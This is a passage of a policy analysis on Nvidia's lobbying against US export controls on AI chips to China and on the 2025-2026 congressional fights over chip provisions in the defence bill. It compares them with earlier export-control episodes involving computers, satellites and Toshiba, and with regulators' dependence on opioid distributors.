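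Revenue is a better-supported motive. Both Nvidia witnesses described Trump haggling over percentages, and Teter said the administration wanted more money for the Treasury. But the sums were small for the federal government, which collects more than $5 trillion a year. If Nvidia had sold all 580,000 approved H200s at $25,000 each, a 25% tariff would have raised about $3.6 billion.

A president might still value a payment of any size if he could present it as a good deal for taxpayers, in which case the fee made it easier for him to say yes. Huang told Congress that the chance to compete in China was "a big gift for us", which suggests that he thought Nvidia had done well even with a 25% fee.

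### Influence is easier to show than capture

Nvidia clearly influenced how officials negotiated the H200 licences. Teter's testimony is direct evidence of this, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his role. Nvidia probably also helped bring about the decision to allow the sales, since Huang sought it, argued for it and settled the price with the person who made the decision. Lobbying and trade talks both seem to have mattered for the H20, and the available evidence isn't enough to separate their effects. Nvidia may have made little difference to the worldwide rule.

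Capture requires more than this. The H200 decision comes closest, because Nvidia worked hard to get it and, judged by the original purpose of the controls, it made the public worse off. But someone who accepts Nvidia's argument about dependence will deny that there was any harm. Beijing later kept most of the chips out, which limited any damage but doesn't settle whether the decision was a good one.

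Nvidia's record also doesn't show the consistent pattern that Carpenter and Moss require for capture. The company lost in October 2023, when BIS barred the A800 and H800, and again in April 2025 over the H20. It never got permission to sell Blackwell chips to China, and in November 2026 the government restricted rentals as well. A regulator captured by Nvidia wouldn't usually make these decisions. One successful campaign can still do lasting harm, though, and Nvidia's run of victories from July 2025 to January 2026 is harder to dismiss than any single victory.

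Better evidence probably exists. Drafts of the H200 conditions from before and after the Chinese companies' edits would show what the government gave up, and the other departments' written objections would show what Kessler overruled. Huang's testimony has been less useful. The House Foreign Affairs Committee counted 138 times that he said "I do not recall," and reported in its summary that he routinely deletes his messages.

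## Why did Congress drop chip limits in 2025 and take them up again in 2026?

Officials could negotiate the H200's terms with Nvidia because the law left the decision to them. Congress can limit that discretion with a statutory floor, a minimum restriction that officials can't waive on their own. Members tried to create one in 2025 and again in 2026 by adding chip measures to the NDAA, the yearly defence bill.

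The NDAA attracts unrelated measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, and a president who vetoes it delays his own defence plans. But congressional leaders negotiate the final text, and they usually want the agreement of the chairs of the committees that handle the subjects it covers. They can therefore drop a widely supported measure from the bill a few weeks before the final vote, without anyone voting to remove it.

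### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, led the first attempt with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over those in China and other adversary countries. If a Chinese company ordered 50,000 chips, the seller would have had to offer them to Americans first and could have exported only those that Americans didn't want. This requirement would cost the seller little when chips are plentiful, but in a shortage it could work almost like an export ban.

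Supporters of the bill argued that American companies shouldn't have to wait behind Chinese ones for scarce chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which would have gained priority, backed it. Nvidia opposed it, as did the Semiconductor Industry Association, which thought it stretched export controls too far. Both sides' arguments depended partly on how many American orders were going unfilled, and Nvidia had far better information about that than any senator did.

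The Senate passed its defence bill, which included GAIN AI, by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025. That count, reported in Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025), is for the whole bill, so it doesn't show how many senators would have supported GAIN AI alone. Faisal (2026) recounts in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia then lobbied, with White House backing, to remove the measure. The final version left it out. The House approved that version in the same week that Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, a sale that GAIN AI could have made much harder.

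Banks brought up the defeat of GAIN AI when Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026. He told Huang that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars" and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. Nvidia disclosed about that much for all its federal lobbying in 2025, so the campaign against the bill must have cost less.

Supporters of the bill got part of what they wanted a month later. In a press release published by the Indiana radio station WBIW as *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), Banks' office claims that the January 2026 rule on the H200 incorporated GAIN AI's "core principles". That is broadly fair, since the rule's conditions also protect American customers' orders. But the administration can rewrite the rule whenever it likes, which it couldn't have done with a law.

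### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks returned in 2026 with the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months. Trump had never allowed those sales, and Banks presented the bill as support for the president's policy.

The ban would last 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026 and the ban started then, it would end in June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. His administration could then allow Blackwell sales unless Congress had renewed the ban.

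Weaker chips, including the H200, would stay available under licence, but the bill would rule out blanket approvals. Before approving a sale, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale wouldn't reduce American supply, divert factory capacity, break existing limits on users or give unauthorised people remote access. The January rule includes similar tests, but exporters do most of the certifying and submit it to BIS.

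Congress would then have 30 days to block a licence, according to Faisal, although a president determined to make the sale might still veto its decision. The bill also covers Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, an addition that the Republican senator Dave McCormick supported. BIS restricted much of that business in a November 2026 rule, so this provision would mainly stop the administration from dropping the restriction by itself.

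### The Chip Security and MATCH Acts

The Chip Security Act addresses diversion by requiring the Commerce Department to make sure that companies shipping advanced AI chips abroad either track the chips' location or monitor their inventory. Tracking might require new software or hardware, while a company can monitor inventory with good records and inspections. Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House, where Foster says it passed out of committee unanimously.

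The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to align their export controls on chipmaking machines with American ones, and would restrict sales and servicing in China by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. American toolmakers have long wanted their foreign rivals to face the same limits they do.

Servicing became one of the main points of negotiation. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and replacement parts, so a ban on servicing could gradually disable machines that Chinese factories already own. Faisal reports that negotiators replaced an outright ban with a requirement for US permission. The size of that concession depends on how many requests officials approve, but it leaves the administration some of the discretion that a ban would have removed. ASML still had a lot to lose, since it expected China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, down from more than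 a third of its sales in 2024.

### From July to the autumn lobbying campaign

All three bills were well advanced before anyone in Congress had reason to discuss Huang's private life. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved them earlier in 2026. In mid-July, senators were preparing to add them to the defence bill, and Banks announced that he had "secured" the AI OVERWATCH Act's place in it. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy condemned the plan at once and warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

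Banks' announcement was premature. The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by only 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). By mid-October the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version, but the full Senate had not passed it (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 9 November, Reuters still described the three chip bills as up for "possible inclusion".

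Nvidia and its rival AMD used the delay to try to repeat the success of 2025. In September they contacted the White House and senior Commerce Department officials more often, and asked the administration to get lawmakers to remove or soften the provisions. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) attributes this account to Politico. Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended a state dinner for Xi Jinping that month. A week later Huang was due at the White House for a meeting on AI with Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who would help decide what went into the final bill.

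The companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips and cut American firms off from a large market. Mills cites a forecast by the investment bank Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about half. Export controls may explain part of this shift, as opponents of the bills could argue, but Beijing was also steering buyers toward Chinese chips and continued to do so after Washington had approved the H200. A law against selling Blackwell chips to China would have cost Nvidia little existing business, since it already wasn't allowed to sell them there, but it would have removed the chance that Trump would later allow those sales.

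Critics also had reasons to oppose the other provisions. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, said the measures could weaken American competitiveness and complicate export control policy. The second concern is valid because BIS can revise a technical threshold within weeks, while Congress might take years to correct one it had set badly. In a 17 November column, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt was still calling for the defence bill to pass without the chip measures. He said Congress should protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

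A former congressional staff member who had dealt with Nvidia for several months told Reuters that people regarded the company as the biggest opponent of the Chip Security and AI OVERWATCH Acts (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

In early November 2026, news organisations reported that Huang, who is married, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of having ties to Chinese intelligence. He confirmed the relationship but says he doesn't believe she is a Chinese agent. He resigned around 12 November and returned as chief executive 11 days later, according to the dates in Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip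 sales?* (2026).

Trump helped Huang return to office. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the president vouched for him. Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of office. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), he also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about his return.

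The allegations left two questions without public answers by early December: whether Alice Huang was working for Chinese intelligence and learned anything useful from the relationship, and whether Megaspeed or its affiliates passed restricted chips to Chinese companies. Such transfers would matter for export controls even if Huang had no connection to any spy agency.

Huang addressed both at the Senate hearing on 3 December. He said the affair had lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, and that he had never seen any sign that she might be linked to China's security services, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He also said the US government had not warned him about her, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). He didn't believe that Megaspeed had diverted chips, but Nvidia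 was still investigating companies with links to Megaspeed and had learned of some of them only from recent news reports.

A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That offers limited reassurance, because when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall." Nash reports that federal investigators were looking into whether companies had unlawfully rerouted chips.

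Huang did admit to the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, that he now believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He and his company had denied such smuggling until the Justice Department brought indictments over it in 2025. He said the problem arose after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, and maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them.

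Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This policy resembles part of what the Chip Security Act would require, which makes Nvidia's objection to the Act harder to defend. But Huang warned that some customers and countries might not accept the software.

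Republicans were as hostile as Democrats. Katie Britt of Alabama called Huang's support for selling older chips to China "totally unacceptable". Pete Ricketts of Nebraska said he didn't believe a word Huang said, and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. On a motion from Thom Tillis, a Republican, the committee also voted to subpoena Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, if he failed to appear on 17 December. The threat was unusual because Republicans controlled the Senate and Lutnick served in a Republican president's cabinet.

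Warren tried to move the discussion away from the affair. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, she said the main questions were how Huang profited by putting national security at risk and "why our government let him do that". She also accused him of lying to the public and investors about his sales to China. Nvidia said his testimony showed that the company complied with export law.

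### The position on 4 December 2026

Scott publicly backed the chip bills for the first time on the morning of the hearing, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures, and Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

As of 4 December, the date of the latest available reports, Congress had not released the final text, which Bloomberg expected within days. The bills still needed a final vote in each chamber and Trump's signature, and Congress could still change or drop them. Around the time of Scott's endorsement, Brendan Steinhauser put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. He runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants the bills to pass.

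Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks Trump would have to sign a defence bill that included the chip measures. Trump wants more defence spending and money for the war with Iran, and he couldn't veto the chip measures without vetoing the rest of the bill. That gives Congress leverage only if the measures stay in the final text. In 2025 the White House helped to remove GAIN AI before the text was final.

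### Scandal, elections or argument?

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Three chip bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | American buyers get the first offer of advanced chips | 18-month bar on Blackwell-class sales, chip monitoring and tighter limits on tools |
| Progress before the final negotiation | In the defence bill that the Senate passed | Approved by a House committee and taken up for the Senate's defence bill |
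| Nvidia | Lobbied against it | Lobbied against the AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts |
| White House | Backed its removal | No comment on the bills as of 9 November |
| Outcome | Left out of the final law | Leaders agreed to include them, but the text was not out by 4 December |

By the autumn of 2025, the full Senate had passed a defence bill that contained GAIN AI, so GAIN AI had arguably come further than the three bills had a year later. The thing to explain is therefore what happened in the final negotiation.

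The elections were probably the least important cause. Democrats won the midterms in early November 2026, but the new members wouldn't take their seats until January, so the old Congress was still writing the defence bill. The chip bills also had Republican sponsors and had been moving since well before the vote. The result may have had an indirect effect, because Republicans who expected a stricter bill in 2027 had a reason to settle in December. Warren told the hearing that Americans had "spoken loudly" in favour of action on AI and promised to fight for it in the next Congress. But she also said that opposition to arming China's military with American AI didn't depend on party or views on AI regulation.

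Changes in the arguments and evidence explain more of the shift. In 2025 the public case for GAIN AI was mainly about American companies' access to chips, which the administration partly addressed with the January rule. By late 2026 critics could also point to smuggling prosecutions, BIS's approval of a large number of H200s, and Huang's admission. Banks and Warren had asked the Commerce Department to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licences for China in March, long before the scandal. The unanimous committee vote on the Chip Security Act suggests that its sponsors had already persuaded colleagues in both parties that diversion was a real problem.

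The evidence on smuggling explains less about the bar on Blackwell sales, because Congress could decide whether Nvidia should sell the chips openly without proof that smugglers existed. Both sides were also using much the same arguments in September 2026 as they had a year earlier. The design of the bill may have mattered more. GAIN AI threatened sales that Trump was about to approve, while the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban only sales he already refused to allow, would expire after 18 months and would leave the H200 on sale under licence. After the hearing, a White House spokesman said that America's most advanced chips must go to American developers, which is hard to reconcile with opposing such a ban.

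The scandal then made it harder to take the bills out. In late September Nvidia was asking the White House for the same help it had received in 2025, and Huang still had access to Trump. Six weeks later, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bills, said it would be "costly for the White House to back Nvidia" in a fight over chips for China. MacKenzie had an interest in saying so, but Republican senators' conduct at the hearing supports his claim. The administration was willing to help Huang get his job back, which may have made it harder to also help Nvidia with the bills. Steinhauser expected a bargain of roughly that kind, though he offered no evidence that anyone had made one.

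Scott's endorsement fits this explanation, since he gave it just before questioning Huang on national television. But the final text was due within days, so he would have had to decide that week even without a scandal. He may also have wanted concessions, such as the softer servicing rules, before he agreed.

The scandal still best explains why the final negotiation went differently, though the AI OVERWATCH Act's more modest demands explain it almost as well. The scandal had such a large effect only because the bills were already written. Its effect also fits Pepper Culpepper's theory that business loses influence over technical policy once the public is watching. Nvidia had relied heavily on one executive's friendship with one president, and the scandal made that friendship a reason for senators of both parties to vote for limits on the company's sales.

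## What happened to earlier export controls on computers, satellites and machine tools?

Congress wrote export limits on satellites into law after a scandal in 1998, as the bills of 2026 would do for chips. The satellite law stayed in force for nearly 14 years and did some damage of its own. Congress also tried to slow the loosening of controls on fast computers, and to punish Toshiba, a Japanese electronics company whose subsidiary had helped the Soviet Union build quieter submarines. In those two cases the companies got most of what they wanted.

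### Computers: a rising speed limit

In the 1990s, the US government decided whether a computer needed an export licence based on its speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and its destination. It sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell any computer to close allies in tier 1, and almost no fast ones to tier 4 countries such as Iran. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

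| Date | Fastest computer a tier 3 buyer could get without a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

President Clinton also raised the limits in July 1999 and February 2000. In six years the limit rose 95-fold for military buyers and 27-fold for civilian ones. Even the last limit equals only 0.19 trillion operations per second, while Nvidia's cut-down H20 chip performs about 296 trillion, though these are simpler operations.

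The Clinton administration based the 1996 increase largely on a Stanford University study it had commissioned. The study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already on sale worldwide and therefore uncontrollable, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence or analysis behind this conclusion. The study was also supposed to assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, but its principal author said the government didn't have enough data.

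After the change, computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 financial year to 42 in 1997. Sellers now had to decide themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military, which can require information that only the government has. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

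Congress responded in the NDAA for 1998. The act required the president to justify every change in the limit with a report on whether foreign companies sold comparable computers, what military uses the newly unrestricted computers could have, and how those uses would affect US security. Exporters had to tell the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within 10 days, the sale needed a licence.

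The law slowed the increases slightly but didn't stop any of them. Clinton and George W. Bush raised the limit five times after the law passed. GAO kept finding the justifications inadequate, but as an auditor it couldn't block the increases. In 2000, GAO told Congress that it couldn't even assess the case for the July 1999 increase, because the administration hadn't clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable".

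### The letter behind the last increase

In August 2001 an industry group called the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports wrote to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. Its two chairmen were the head of government affairs at the computer maker Unisys and the head of the Information Technology Industry Council, the trade association that criticised the chip bills in 2026. Industry representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. They also said that China was the long-term market that mattered, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed the same.

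The president's report to Congress repeated the forecast and named ten companies. When auditors contacted them for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one. Commerce officials said they hadn't done their own study of foreign supply because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials added that the department lacked the resources.

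Little business was at stake in the short run. In 2001 companies applied for 16 licences to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the Commerce Department approved all but one. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year. The higher limit therefore mainly freed exporters from applying for licences and from the conditions that licences usually set on where a computer could go and how it could be used. The government was already struggling to enforce those conditions, and more than 700 checks on computers in China were overdue.

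Commerce denied that the letter was the only cause. It pointed out that most of the 33 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum for coordinating export controls, wanted to abolish the limits on computers. GAO replied that Commerce and Defense officials had confirmed that the letter started the formal process. Both accounts can be true, since an industry request is more likely to succeed when officials already have other reasons to agree.

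### How much of the increase was reasonable?

Some increase in the limits was unavoidable because ordinary computers were getting faster. If speeds doubled every 18 months, a common rule of thumb at the time, they rose 16-fold between January 1996 and January 2002. To keep pace, the civilian limit would have had to rise from 7,000 to 112,000 MTOPS, and the military limit from 2,000 to 32,000.

Buyers could also link ordinary machines into clusters. By 1999 engineers had built clusters with speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the limits on single machines ineffective for that reason. Raising the limit to 28,000 MTOPS therefore looks overdue, and 85,000 is at least defensible for civilian buyers.

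The jump to 190,000 exceeded all of these benchmarks, and industry's main evidence for it was wrong. But the increase was probably premature rather than baseless. The Wassenaar countries raised their own limit to 190,000 in December 2002, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). The State Department admitted that the justification had gaps but argued that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control. But an October 2001 Defense Department study had found that clusters still didn't match the best single machines.

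The missing military analysis is harder to excuse. The sellers had supplied the forecast, but they couldn't do this part for the government. Computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own needs, and a 2001 Energy Department report said that even 10,000 would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The president's report acknowledged that most US military applications ran on computers below the new limit, but it didn't discuss how useful such machines would be to countries like China and Russia, which already knew how to use them. Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen the limit according to the market and what they thought they could control.

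The 1998 law also made the mistake of fixing the unit of measurement while leaving the limit open to lobbying. It required officials to measure speed in MTOPS, which both government and industry experts considered outdated by 2000. Commerce said it couldn't replace the measure without a new law. In December 2001, US officials cited the requirement as one reason for opposing a European proposal to drop MTOPS from the international rules.

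### Satellites: from State to Commerce and back

American companies began using Chinese rockets to launch satellites in 1990. Helping with these launches could also help China build missiles, because launch rockets and missiles share engines, propellants and other components. The State Department licensed most satellites as munitions, but in 1992 it transferred licensing of the less sensitive communications satellites to the Commerce Department. Manufacturers preferred Commerce because they expected it to be faster and more predictable.

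Which department controlled a satellite's export mattered in 1993, when the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese organisations over missile-related sales to Pakistan. The State Department said the sanctions barred all satellite exports to China, and the Commerce Department disagreed. The heads of the satellite makers Hughes and Martin Marietta lobbied the White House. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology updated in 2003, Clinton then accepted a reading of the sanctions that allowed the export of two satellites under Commerce's control but not five under State's.

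In October 1995, Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided that his department should keep its remaining authority over communications satellites. President Clinton reversed that decision in March 1996, and the transfer to the Commerce Department took effect in November. The manufacturers probably helped bring this about, but the lobbying by Hughes that the Congressional Research Service describes dates from 1993 and 1994 and concerned sanctions and satellite exports in general. According to The Space Review, the new system had safeguards, since Commerce had to refer applications to four other agencies and a majority of the five decided the licensing conditions.

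The scandal concerned the explosions of two Chinese rockets carrying American satellites, in January 1995 and February 1996. Hughes investigated the first explosion, and a committee led by another manufacturer, Loral, reviewed China's investigation of the second. Both companies gave China technical findings that could help it build more reliable rockets. A single Commerce Department official had cleared the Hughes report without consulting the State or Defense Departments. Loral's committee sent its report to China before consulting the State Department.

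In April 1998 the *New York Times* reported that both companies were under criminal investigation. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996, but Justice Department investigators reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced Clinton. That October Clinton signed a defence act that returned control of satellite exports to the State Department from March 1999, although he strongly opposed that provision.

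Congress had acted before its main investigation was over. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox approved its findings in late December 1998, and a declassified version came out the following May. That version, the U.S. House Select Committee's *U.S. National Security and Military/Commercial Concerns with the People's Republic of China* (1999), concluded that Hughes and Loral had helped China without the required licences. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence that American technology had gone into the long-range missiles China had already deployed, but thought the information could improve present and future ones. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes' satellite business, settled for $32 million.

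The new law didn't fit the problem well. Both launch-failure reviews took place before the 1996 transfer took effect, so the transfer can't have caused them. The officials who wrote the transfer had also required a State Department licence for future reviews. Congress could have strengthened that requirement without treating every commercial satellite as a weapon.

But the law lasted for more than a decade. When the White House considered an executive order to give Commerce a continuing role, the chairmen of six congressional committees warned against it, and the State Department soon said no new order was needed. In 2001 one House committee voted to give most satellites back to Commerce, but another removed the measure, and the full House never voted on it. The requirement ended on 2 January 2013, when Obama signed a defence act that repealed it and allowed the president to move satellites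 back to Commerce (Office of Space Commerce, *Law Clears Way for Satellites to be Removed from U.S. Munitions List*, 2013). By contrast, BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide chip rule of January 2025 after four months.

The same feature made the law too rigid. It covered sales to friendly countries as well as to China, and no president could change that. The White House's *Release of National Security Report on Revising U.S. Export Controls on Satellites* described satellites as the only items on the munitions list whose controls the president could not legally adjust.

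### How much business did American satellite makers lose?

Industry groups blamed the 1998 law, which put satellites under the arms export rules known as ITAR, for a large loss of market share. SatNews (2012) reports an Aerospace Industries Association estimate that US manufacturers had lost about $21 billion. *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, a paper from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), discusses a study that gives other figures.

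| Measure of the US share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for high-orbit commercial satellites, compared with Europe | 76% in 1997 | 45% in 2000 |
| World satellite manufacturing, in the study CSIS discusses | 63% in 1996–98 | 41% in 2002–05 |
| World satellite manufacturing, according to the Aerospace Industries Association | 65% | As low as 30% |

The Congressional Research Service, the source for the first row, notes that others blamed weaker demand after 2000. The American share in that row represents 19 orders in 1997 and 13 in 2000, which implies that total American and European orders rose from 25 to about 29, so weaker demand can't explain the fall in the American share. But 1997 was a peak year, and with so few orders, each one changes the share by three or four percentage points.

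A slump reduces everyone's sales, so by itself it doesn't explain why customers moved to Europe. The French company Alcatel advertised satellites free of American parts, and its market share rose from around 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, according to The Space Review. That is good evidence that some buyers wanted to avoid the US rules. But a 2001 GAO report found that State and Commerce took similar amounts of time to issue licences. The law probably cost American companies some business, but the $21 billion estimate came from a trade group campaigning to change it.

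The 2013 act preserved an effective ban on satellite sales to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism but gave the president discretion over other satellite exports, according to SpaceNews. The ban was the part of the law that the scandal had been about. Before moving a type of satellite off the munitions list, the president had to determine that this served national security and notify Congress.

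### Toshiba's customers come to its defence

The Toshiba case was about how to punish a company for breaking export rules. During the Cold War, the United States, Japan and most of their Western allies limited sales to communist countries through a group called CoCom. In the early 1980s, Toshiba's subsidiary Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with equipment for cutting submarine propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Case* explains that the machines could make propellers smoother and therefore quieter, making submarines harder to track. Toshiba Machine's contract was worth $17 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

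In June 1987 the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba imports, worth about $2 billion a year, for two to five years. Hundreds of American companies then asked for leniency, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*. Apple bought its LaserWriter printer from a Toshiba subsidiary, and companies including IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard reportedly bought Toshiba parts. Some companies kept quiet in public to hide from competitors how much they depended on Toshiba.

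Toshiba paid one law firm $4.3 million for a year's work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*. Senator John Heinz, who wanted stricter disclosure rules for foreign lobbying, said the whole campaign cost more than $9 million. The law firm's lead lawyer said most of its fees paid for a strict new compliance plan and an investigation that found the parent company wasn't involved in the sale. Toshiba used the plan to persuade the Reagan administration to oppose harsh sanctions.

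The sanctions Congress passed in 1988 fully banned only Toshiba Machine's products. They restricted the parent company's sales to the US government for three years. Exemptions were likely to protect most of those sales, which came to about $100 million a year, or a twentieth of the imports the Senate had voted to ban.

Lobbying wasn't the only reason for the weaker sanctions. Reagan's officials wanted Japan to enforce its export rules better and thought harsh sanctions would make this harder. A government paper in the CIA's archive warned that mandatory sanctions could invite retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate. The import ban would also have hurt many American companies that had done nothing wrong. The weaker sanctions may well have been better policy, even though Toshiba's money helped bring them about.

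### Which lessons apply to AI chips?

In *H200*, the technology policy analyst James Lewis uses all three cases to argue against chip controls. He says such controls damage American companies and encourage other countries to build substitutes, and that tighter limits on machine tools drove American toolmakers out of business. The satellite case gives him some support. The machine-tool claim is weaker because he doesn't separate the effects of the controls and foreign competition. On computers, GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* contradicts him, since US manufacturers told auditors they had lost no tier 3 sales to foreign rivals.

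Engineers can link weaker AI chips together, as they could with the old computers and as Huawei does now, so limiting each chip does not limit their combined power. Current rules try to address this by also restricting chips for very large supercomputers. But the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argues that Chinese companies have probably broken that rule already, which suggests that officials still have trouble checking how buyers use exported machines.

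The substitutes are much harder to make now, though. In the 1990s anyone could build a cluster from ordinary computers, but AI developers now rely on specialised chips that only a few companies design and manufacture. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) pointed out this dependence early on. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many usable chips. A chip limit can therefore stay useful for longer than a computer limit could, although officials will still have to raise it eventually.

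Sellers are also arguing again that foreign rivals will take the Chinese market, and officials still depend on them for much of the evidence. In 2002 GAO could test industry's forecast by contacting ten companies, because the forecast included a specific product and date. Nvidia's claim that Chinese developers will come to depend on its technology includes neither, so auditors would find it much harder to disprove.

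Satellites are a poorer match because European companies could replace American satellite makers, while Nvidia's main rival in China is Huawei, which US policy was holding back anyway. The AI OVERWATCH Act would also avoid the satellite law's worst fault, because it covers only China and other countries of concern and expires after 18 months. However, *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for today, argues that export control systems grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages allies to defect.

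Toshiba's American customers stood to lose their supplies if Congress acted, whereas Nvidia's may lose supplies to China if it doesn't, according to analysts cited in CSIS's *Export Controls*. Microsoft and Amazon therefore had reason to back the GAIN AI Act. They would probably change sides if Congress tried to punish Nvidia by restricting its sales in the United States, because they need its chips even more than Apple needed Toshiba's printers.

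## What happened when other regulators depended on a few powerful firms?

Officials who set export controls on computers relied on the sellers mainly for forecasts about foreign competition. Some regulators of domestic industries have relied on companies for much more. The US drug agency expected distributors to report their own suspicious sales, and the aviation regulator let Boeing employees check Boeing's designs on its behalf. The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac depended on Congress for its yearly budget, and those companies lobbied Congress. All three regulators ran into serious trouble. The chemical company DuPont is a different case. It spent more than ten years resisting limits on a product it dominated, then came to support them.

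### Opioid distributors and the power to stop shipments

Distributors carry drugs from manufacturers to pharmacies. Three of them, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, handled nearly 85% of the country's legal drugs, according to *Inside the drug industry's plan to defeat the DEA*, a Washington Post investigation by Higham, Horwitz and colleagues that drew on company documents released in a lawsuit. Distributors must tell the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) about suspicious orders, such as a small pharmacy suddenly asking for far more painkillers than usual. The DEA couldn't watch every shipment, so it depended on these reports.

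The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) made poor use of the reports it received from drug manufacturers and distributors. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the DEA's central database held reports from only eight of about 1,400 of these companies. Most of the others sent their reports to field offices, and the DEA couldn't find them when the inspector general asked. By 2013, the DEA had also raised its yearly limit on oxycodone production to more than four times the 2002 level.

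The agency's strongest tool was the immediate suspension order, which stops a company, pharmacy or doctor from handling controlled drugs before any hearing takes place. An order to show cause is slower, because the recipient can keep working while it argues its case. The inspector general counted both:

| Financial year | Immediate suspension orders | Orders to show cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | 50 |
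| 2009 | 28 | 74 |
| 2010 | 38 | 65 |
| 2011 | 59 | 65 |
| 2012 | 45 | 55 |
| 2013 | 14 | 43 |
| 2014 | 8 | 32 |
| 2015 | 5 | 62 |
| 2016 | 10 | 56 |
| 2017 | 6 | 79 |

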